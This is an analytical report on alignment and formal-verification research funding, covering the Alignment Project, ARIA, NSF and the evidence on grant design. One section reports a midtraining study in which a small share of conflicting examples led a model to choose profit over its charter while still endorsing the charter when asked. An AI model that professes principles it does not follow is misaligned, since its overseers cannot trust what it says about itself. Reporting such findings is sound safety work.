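First-round projects that started in autumn 2023 and lasted three years have just ended. Their public summaries are due by early 2027 and should provide more complete evidence.

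### The Alignment Project's experiment on motives

Developers can't show a model every situation it will meet, so they want it to learn motives that carry over to new situations. Alignment midtraining is one way to encourage this. After initial training on general text and before teaching the model to respond to users, developers train it on many documents that describe how it should behave.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust the results are, with funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. A model could either follow a charter of seven rules or choose whatever made the most profit. The experiment had three main steps:

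1. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
2. They gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.
3. They tested it on cases where the charter and profit led to different choices.

The model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the experiment was repeated with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, the model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

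Another experiment tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but not practised. The worked examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a similar model that had not read the documents. In a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%.

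In another model, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, replaced the worked examples. When the model answered without reasoning first, the benefit from the charter documents fell from 34 percentage points to 8. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

The drop from 90% to 13% is less surprising given that the 164 conflicting examples were the only worked examples that distinguished between the two motives. The other 98% fitted both. A company would probably include many clear examples of the behaviour it wanted, and Baines and colleagues found that midtraining works well when combined with complete examples of that kind. The task was also fictional, and the researchers acknowledge that companies' methods may differ from theirs.

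Even so, the experiment is directly relevant to advanced AI, because it tests a current alignment technique on fairly large language models. It also bears on the project's independence from its corporate funders. Anthropic belongs to the coalition behind the Alignment Project and has published research in favour of such training. Baines and colleagues cite this research but conclude that public evidence does not justify confidence that midtraining solves the central difficulties of alignment. Their paper is an example of a grantee criticising a funder's methods, though one paper can't show that every grantee is free to do so.

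The paper appeared in September 2026, seven months after AISI announced the grants. Few other results from the 60 projects seem to have appeared, which is unsurprising given how recently they started.

### What is left for ARIA after Anthropic's proofs?

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

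All the libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests whether programs crash by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for every permitted input under 64 megabytes.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, describes how Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, and how Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, an established proof checker. One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs totalled about 180 million lines, a figure that *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines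 of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) also gives. Claude also found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them.

ARIA changed course because it forecast that general-purpose models would soon do the work it had planned to buy from a specialised organisation, and the result strongly supports that forecast. The result is less encouraging for the toolkit ARIA chose to fund instead, because Claude wrote these proofs for a checker that existed long before Safeguarded AI.

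Another Anthropic project is better evidence for the toolkit. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an attempt to have Claude put the theorem's proof, originally 129 pages long, into a form that a computer can check. Early attempts failed, and Claude succeeded after the researchers switched to a platform called Prove2Me. Better tools can therefore make a large difference even with a very capable model. But organisations other than ARIA are also building them. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who began the project, also has a group at Columbia University that develops tools for this kind of work.

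ARIA's best opportunity is probably in specifications. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't establish that the program does its job. For example, a login program that accepted every password could still be proved never to crash. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, according to OpenNET. But engineers had already written down what that code should do.

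Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they benefit if expertise in these areas is valued, but the login example supports their argument. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that TLA+, a popular specification language, can't express some properties. ARIA's work on drawing specifications out of experts addresses the difficulty of specification, although that feature of its tools is unfinished.

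Getting verified software into use also takes work. Claude's proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, whereas most servers use other processors. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for their adoption. ARIA's cybersecurity call follows a similar strategy. Of its suggested targets, the code that reads incoming SSH messages now seems to need public money least, because it resembles what Claude has already verified. Proving that the server admits only authorised users requires a much more detailed specification.

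### Additionality

Companies would probably have verified some of ARIA's targets without it. Ten days after ARIA announced that it had stopped the machine learning competition, Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that he thinks this has now happened, and reports a rapid increase in verification start-ups.

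As a hypothetical example, suppose each of ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects has a 0.5 chance of delivering a verified component, and there is independently a 0.6 chance that a company would have verified the same component anyway. ARIA would deliver four components on average, but only 1.6 of them would be additional, meaning that no company would have verified them. If ARIA chose components with only a 0.2 chance of attracting a company, the additional number would double to 3.2. ARIA could therefore gain more by choosing neglected targets than by finding somewhat better teams. It can also add value by working faster. If its team finishes a component in 2027 that a company would have finished in 2029, users get two extra years of protection.

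ARIA's theory grants supported lines of research that were already under way. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) set out a general theory of systems that interact with their surroundings four years before the programme began. In February 2025 another group, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, published a category theory of stability in *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), which Myers co-wrote, lists assume-guarantee reasoning and Lyapunov functions as subjects for future work, but it appeared after the ARIA grants had started. Somebody might well have combined these ideas eventually even without the grants.

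The grants may still have helped produce the result sooner. ARIA lists Capucci as an independent researcher, and a mathematician without a permanent university salary may have to do other work if a grant application fails. For an established professor, the same money might only replace another grant. ARIA could test this by asking grantees how much time they would have spent on the research without the grant, although people who want more funding have a reason to exaggerate.

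Development of CatColab also probably began before ARIA's first agreements with Topos. *CatColab* (Patterson, 2024) announced the tool with a working demonstration in October 2024, within about two months of those agreements. Topos does not mention ARIA in its notes on the June 2026 release. ARIA's money may have paid for later features, but it is unclear which ones.

Shared funding makes the Alignment Project's contribution hard to measure. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for all of Baines and colleagues' experiments, the public money added nothing to them, though it may have freed Coefficient's money for something else. If the experiments needed both grants, adding up the papers each funder supported would count this one twice. One of the paper's six authors now works at Resolution, which also has a large grant from Coefficient, so at least part of the team had access to other money.

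The same question applies to NSF's grant to Brown, who was already working on verifying alignment. The grant may still have allowed Brown to hire students or attempt a more ambitious project.

### Why counting papers can't rank the programmes

Even a complete list of papers would mostly reflect how old the programmes are. By December 2026, NSF's 20 known projects had run for about 51 project-years in total (11 projects for three years and nine for two), and the Alignment Project's 60 grants had run for at most 50. Research takes time to publish, so these similar totals don't make the programmes' paper counts comparable. If a typical project produces nothing in its first year, NSF's projects have had about 31 productive project-years and the Alignment Project's have had none.

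The programmes also have different goals. ARIA funds software and verified programs, and released tools such as Petrinaut are not included in a count of papers. AISI wants ideas from many disciplines, so a mathematical paper that introduces a new approach could matter more than several small experiments. NSF's researchers publish on robots and control systems, where a good result may have little to do with advanced AI. Publishing habits also differ by field, since a theorist may spend a year on one proof while a machine learning team produces several papers from the same set of experiments.

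The value of negative results is especially hard to measure by counting papers. If Baines and colleagues' finding holds for companies' own models, it could keep developers from relying on a weak safeguard, but it counts as only one paper. A programme that funded ten papers on routine improvements to the same safeguard would appear ten times as productive by that measure.

All three funders considered applicants' ability to carry out the work, and researchers with strong records tend to publish whether or not they win a particular grant. A programme could therefore have an impressive list of papers even if most would have been written without its funding.

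Estimating the effect of the money requires knowing what similar researchers did without it. AISI could compare its grantees with the 41 teams it shortlisted but rejected, especially those that came close to winning. If most of the rejected teams carried out the same projects with other funding, the grants probably made little difference to who worked on alignment. The case that the grants drew people into the field would be much stronger if those teams went back to other subjects. None of the three funders appears to have published such a comparison, although AISI already has the proposals and reviewers' assessments it would need to start one.

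## What studies of other research funders show

The alignment programmes are too young to show which design works best, but other research funders have decades of records. Studies of those records mostly find that small grants produce more papers and citations per pound than large ones. Fewer studies examine how funders draw scientists to new topics or manage projects, and some of these support the methods of focused programmes. Almost all the evidence comes from medicine, energy and university science.

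### Grant size

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely. Much of the empirical work also showed output levelling off, or growing more slowly, as grants got larger. These measurements are more useful than the arguments, which are weak evidence because researchers who write about funding may prefer a system that gives grants to more researchers.

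In one of the best-known studies, Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed university researchers in three disciplines who held grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They counted each researcher's papers, citations and highly cited papers, and recorded the citations to the most successful one. The supplement to *Big Science vs. Little Science* uses a simple formula to show what is at stake:

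I = aF^b

Here I is a researcher's impact, F is the size of the grant, and a and b are constants. Suppose a researcher with $10,000 publishes one paper and the funder has $1 million. If b is 0.5, one researcher with all the money publishes 10 papers, while 100 researchers with $10,000 each publish a total of 100. If b is 1.5, the single researcher publishes 1,000 papers and the group still publishes 100. Large grants are therefore better only if b is above 1, that is, if returns are convex.

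Fortin and Currie found that impact generally grew more slowly than funding. Researchers who also had money from Canada's health research council were no more productive than those without it, and researchers whose grants increased did not predictably achieve more.

Comparisons like this can be biased in either direction. Funders tend to give larger grants to researchers with stronger records, which should make large grants look better than they are. But some subjects need expensive equipment, which can make large grants look worse than they are. A chemist who buys a $200,000 instrument will probably publish fewer papers per dollar than a theorist with a laptop, even if the chemist would not have done better with less money.

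*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) compared the funding of 12,720 researchers in Quebec from 1998 to 2012 with the papers they published between 2000 and 2013. As funding rose, each extra dollar generally produced fewer papers and less impact, and the best-funded researchers did not stand out on either measure. This is still a correlation, but the sample is much larger than Fortin and Currie's and covers many more than their three disciplines.

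Citations may be a poor measure for a young field that mainly needs new ideas. Ryosuke Ohniwa and colleagues instead identified keywords that later became prominent in life science and medicine, and checked which Japanese researchers had used them before and after winning grants. Researchers generated more of these keywords when they had larger grants, but grants of under 5 million yen a year (roughly £30,000) produced the most keywords per yen. Funding many researchers was more effective than giving larger sums to a few with excellent records in a limited number of fields (Medical Xpress, 2023).

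A keyword becomes prominent only if many other scientists adopt it, so this method misses good ideas that nobody took up. The researchers also had a small stake in the answer. According to the University of Tsukuba, the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, whose grants they were assessing, supported their work through one of its grant categories for smaller projects.

Researchers also seem to vary enormously in productivity, so a funder that could identify the most productive ones would gain a great deal by giving them more money. The Quebec results suggest that funders either can't identify them reliably or give them more than they can use well.

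### Thresholds that averages can hide

Returns can fall across a whole funding system even if some projects within it have increasing returns. Suppose a funder supports 100 researchers. Eighty can get a result with £50,000 each. The other 20 need £1 million each for a shared facility or a team of engineers, and would achieve nothing with less.

Suppose that, of 100 projects, 80 need £50,000 each to produce a result and 20 need £1 million. If every project receives £50,000, the funder spends £5 million and gets 80 results. If every project receives £1 million, it spends £100 million and gets 100. An analyst who plotted these totals would see steeply diminishing returns, because the extra £95 million adds only 20 results. Yet within each of the 20 expensive projects, the first £950,000 produces nothing and the result depends on the last £50,000. A funder that knew how much each project needed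 could get all 100 results for £24 million.

The Canadian council's ordinary grants are usually worth tens of thousands of dollars a year, and Ohniwa and colleagues' most efficient grants were about the same size. Data on grants of that size provide very little evidence about an £18 million organisation. The PLOS blog, which discussed the Canadian results, accepted that large grants are indispensable for some projects.

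For example, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the team behind the verified operating system core seL4 spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their proof tools. At the £150,000 per researcher per year assumed earlier, these 22 person-years would cost £3.3 million. Half a proof would have given users no guarantee, and 22 separate one-year grants would probably not have produced a complete one. The work on tools also benefited later projects, which a count of the team's own papers would not show.

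The studies of grant size therefore apply best to work that one researcher or a small group can finish on their own. In alignment, this includes much of the theory and some experiments on smaller models. The studies don't apply well to building a common language for proofs or a secure computing facility.

### The price of a new topic

An alignment funder often wants researchers to work on something they would not have chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated what this costs, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH lets scientists propose almost any medical research, but it also requests applications on particular subjects and sets aside money for them. Myers studied several hundred of these requests from the late 2000s, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each.

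Myers used software to compare the text of each request with every potential applicant's earlier papers. The software gives more weight to rare terms, so two documents that both discuss biofilms count as closer than two that both mention DNA. Myers then modelled each scientist's decision to apply, based on the money available, the likely number of competitors and how far the request was from the scientist's earlier work. Comparing the effects of money and distance shows how much more money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

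Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Examples in Myers's online appendix show how small such a step is. A scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. One step further away is a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys. An earlier draft of the paper put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year, according to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

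Money also had much less influence than familiarity on who applied. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The estimate may be too high for alignment. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have avoided those subjects for reasons other than distance. Biomedical scientists also need costly equipment, often over $100,000 per item, whereas an economist who turns to AI incentives can keep using the same computer. NIH applicants could also always propose their own topic in the open competition, which made it easier to refuse to change topics.

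Even so, the result helps explain why NSF's safe learning grants went mostly to researchers who already did similar work. The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000. If a theorist needed four times that to move one step further from their existing work, the grant would have to be £1.8 million, well above the usual maximum of £1 million.

AISI arranged its agenda by discipline, which was a cheaper way to attract newcomers because they could work on problems close to their existing research. But some applicants may change only how they describe their work. AISI could use Myers's method to help detect this, by comparing each grantee's new papers with their old ones.

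Another drawback of drawing people far from their field is that, across science and patenting, researchers' work tends to have less impact the further they move from what they did before. This effect has grown over the past five decades, and it also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. However, Myers found that the scientists who won targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

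### Programme directors and expert reviewers

ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, is the best-measured agency of this kind. Its programme directors usually stay for three years and build each programme around a technical target. For example, a battery programme in 2010 aimed for $250 per kilowatt-hour when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. The programme divided $35 million among 10 teams, an average of $3.5 million each, which is similar to the awards in ARIA's cybersecurity call.

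ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but the director can recommend any proposal, whatever its score. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares the projects that directors chose from 2009 to 2015 with those that the scores alone would have selected. About half of the funded projects had low scores. Directors were more likely to choose a proposal if reviewers disagreed about it, especially if at least one strongly supported it, and they seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called creative.

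Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 2. Both average 4, so they tie in a ranking by average score. A director who wants a small chance of a breakthrough may prefer the second, because the reviewer who gave it a 2 may have marked it down only because the idea was unfamiliar.

On short-term measures, projects with low reviewer scores did as well on average as the other funded projects. This is good evidence that directors can overrule reviewers without an obvious loss, but it doesn't show that they choose better than reviewers would. ARPA-E has no results for the high-scoring proposals its directors rejected, which might have done better. The measures are also a poor guide to whether an idea will matter in 20 years. Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some companies that have ARPA-E funding.

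*Know when to fold 'em*, an earlier paper by Goldstein and Kearney, covers what directors do after an award. Directors can end a project, or cut or extend its budget or timetable. They made changes often, mostly to timetables, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. In the simple model of pilots, much of the benefit comes from enlarging successful projects, so evidence that directors act on failures supports only part of the case for staged funding.

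Goldstein told Physics Today that companies with ARPA-E money patented at twice the rate after their award, even allowing for other influences. Goldstein and other colleagues had followed 25 funded start-ups and compared them with rejected applicants and similar clean-energy companies. The funded start-ups did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than the similar companies. ARPA-E may therefore have helped them invent things without helping them much to sell them. The small sample makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the agency's skill at choosing companies.

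A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, attributed ARPA-E's success partly to its directors' authority and to active project management. This was the committee's expert judgement from studying one agency, without comparing it to a similar agency that lacked those features.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) recommends the ARPA model for research that has a clear mission, involves early-stage technology where progress could soon accelerate, and belongs to a field where good ideas have trouble getting funded. Verified software fits this description fairly well. Alignment as a whole fits less well, because researchers disagree about what would count as success. The paper offers a framework based on a few agencies, and two of its four authors also produced much of the evidence on ARPA-E.

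### Patience

Other evidence favours giving researchers more freedom. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder. In the period they covered, the institute appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time, let them change subject and was lenient at the first renewal. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 of these scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants, mostly from NIH. NIH gave shorter grants and was less tolerant of failure.

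The institute's investigators published nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as the comparison group's record would predict. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking greater risks. The method adjusts for the scientists' earlier careers, but the institute may still have chosen people who were about to do exceptional work. It also gave them more money, so its patience may not explain the whole difference.

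*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American academics, describing hypothetical grants of random size and length and asking how each would change their research. Only respondents with tenure (a permanent post) said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks. Respondents in general said both longer and larger grants would make them less concerned with speed. The weakness of this method is that people may not behave as they predict.

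Even ordinary grants are more flexible than their contracts suggest. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who commonly changed their projects between winning a grant and publishing. Some followed up accidental discoveries, for example, or abandoned work that had failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers, as well as programme directors, can often redirect a project. Researchers know more about the work than a director does, although the director can move money to another team.

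A funder can be patient with researchers and still be strict about projects. For example, it could close a failed attempt at verification after a year and let the same team spend the rest of its grant on something else. Evidence from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports keeping the team, and evidence from ARPA-E supports dropping the attempt.

### HACMS: a focused programme that met its goal

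DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran in the 2010s, is the closest precedent for ARIA's cybersecurity projects. It aimed to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over remotely. One part of the programme began with a small quadcopter and then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a crew.

Two existing systems, seL4 and CompCert, gave DARPA confidence that the approach could work. CompCert is a verified compiler, which turns programs into instructions that a processor can run. DARPA then divided the remaining work among specialised teams. Galois, which ARIA now funds, wrote a programming language that prevents common memory errors. An Australian group built operating systems, and a third team made tools for combining proofs about separate components.

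For the quadcopter, the teams proved three main properties:

- The software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which rules out many common attacks.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender.
- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

Professional attackers had the source code and design documents throughout. A report for the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017) describes their role as "the voice of the offense", which kept the verification teams focused on realistic attacks. DARPA held tests at the start and at the end of each of three 18-month phases.

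| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Six weeks with the original vehicles | They found serious flaws in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | Six weeks to attack the new quadcopter remotely | They could not break in |
| Phase 2 | Six weeks, plus full control of one section of the onboard computer | They could not break in remotely, or reach the flight controls from that section |
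| Phase 3 | Malware from a maintenance worker or inside a camera | The helicopter stayed within its permitted area |

In the second and most demanding phase, the teams left an unverified camera program running on Linux and used seL4 to isolate it, because engineers rarely replace all the software on a vehicle. The attackers then attacked from inside the Linux section during a flight. They destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Researchers who want to contain an untrusted AI agent face a similar problem, and this test shows that a small verified component can protect a system that contains a large unverified one.

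The programme also met its schedule. The new quadcopter was ready to be attacked after 16 months, and the helicopter flew with verified software 18 months earlier than planned. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The guarantees had limits. DARPA assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded physical attacks. Someone could still jam the radio, because the proof covered only messages that arrived. The first secure quadcopter also had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by GPS.

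CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, shows how a false assumption can undermine a proof. A testing tool found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware, while about six years of processor time spent on testing found no faulty output from the verified part. The red team in ARIA's cybersecurity projects is looking for mistakes like those in CompCert.

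Kathleen Fisher and her two co-authors are not neutral, since she led HACMS and they worked at DARPA. But the attackers' failure to break in is much better evidence than a funder's opinion of its own programme, because DARPA paid them to break in and they had done so at the start.

HACMS had less effect on ordinary software. DARPA says that parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted its tools. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher also credits it with a clause in an American defence law that told the Defense Department to study formal methods. This was a modest result, and most critical software remained unverified. HACMS shows that a focused programme can solve a hard technical problem, but it does not show that others will use the solution.

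### Remembering the successes

People who argue for focused programmes tend to cite successes, such as HACMS, ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) and wartime medicine. During the Second World War, the US government funded medical research on specific problems, along with clinical trials and manufacturing, and helped get penicillin into mass production. These examples show that focused programmes can succeed, but not how often they do.

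Suppose historians remember five great successes from one research funder. The funder may have run 10 focused programmes that each had a 50% chance of success, or 50 that each had a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is five in both cases, so the successes alone can't show which is closer to the truth. To estimate the success rate, one would need a record of every programme, including those that failed.

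DARPA has had expensive disappointments. Between 1983 and 1993 it spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to develop machine intelligence for uses such as self-driving military vehicles. The initiative improved several technologies but did not achieve that aim. HACMS and penicillin had an advantage over the initiative because scientists had shown that their central ideas worked before governments paid to develop them.

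*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the many explanations of DARPA's success, including ambitious goals, temporary teams, independence and a large enough portfolio, as predictions that still need testing. The portfolio explanation counts against betting everything on one agenda, since it implies that DARPA could withstand the failure of some programmes. Goldstein and Kearney's data are more useful than these explanations because they include unsuccessful projects, but they cover projects within one agency, not whole programmes.

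### What carries over to alignment research

The findings on grant size and on changing topics conflict if a funder wants to attract newcomers to a field. Small grants produce the most papers per pound, but mainly from researchers continuing their own work, and they may be too small to make an established scientist change topic. For example, the Alignment Project's Canadian grants, of perhaps £90,000 each, could pay for a graduate student to work on a related question but are unlikely to move a whole laboratory into alignment research.

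Small grants could still bring in people who have not yet settled on a specialism. A doctoral student has few earlier papers to move away from and no laboratory to re-equip. AISI's emphasis on track record may therefore have worked against the people it could have attracted for the least money. The studies of established scientists don't directly measure how new researchers respond to small grants. New researchers would also take several years to train.

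Time pressure makes long-term funding harder to justify. A five-year appointment that begins now will end in late 2031, and alignment researchers may need answers before then. The Howard Hughes results also come from biomedicine, where the value of the best papers could take years to become clear. However, a shorter grant would lose some of the benefit of a longer one if it pushed researchers towards projects they knew they could finish.

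The case for letting directors overrule reviewers applies better to alignment research, because it is strongest where experts disagree, as they do about most alignment agendas. A funder could let directors do this in an open call without choosing a single agenda. For instance, AISI could reserve a fifth of its budget for proposals that one expert strongly supports and others reject, then compare their results with those of its other grants.

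A small field makes some risks worse. ARPA-E can replace a failed battery team with another, but perhaps only two or three groups in the world can do a particular kind of alignment work. The same people may also be applicants, reviewers and advisers. Reviewers' scores are then less independent than they look, and choosing a programme director from among the same people would not remove the problem.

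AI may already have changed the costs that these studies measured. Myers's data are from the late 2000s, when scientists entering a new field had little automated help with reading its literature and learning its methods. If an AI system can now teach a cryptographer the basics of alignment and run the first experiments, changing direction may cost much less. AI has also made verification cheaper since HACMS, so a small grant may now be enough for a project that once needed a DARPA programme. Both changes favour open calls, except for projects where the main remaining expense is a secure facility or computing.
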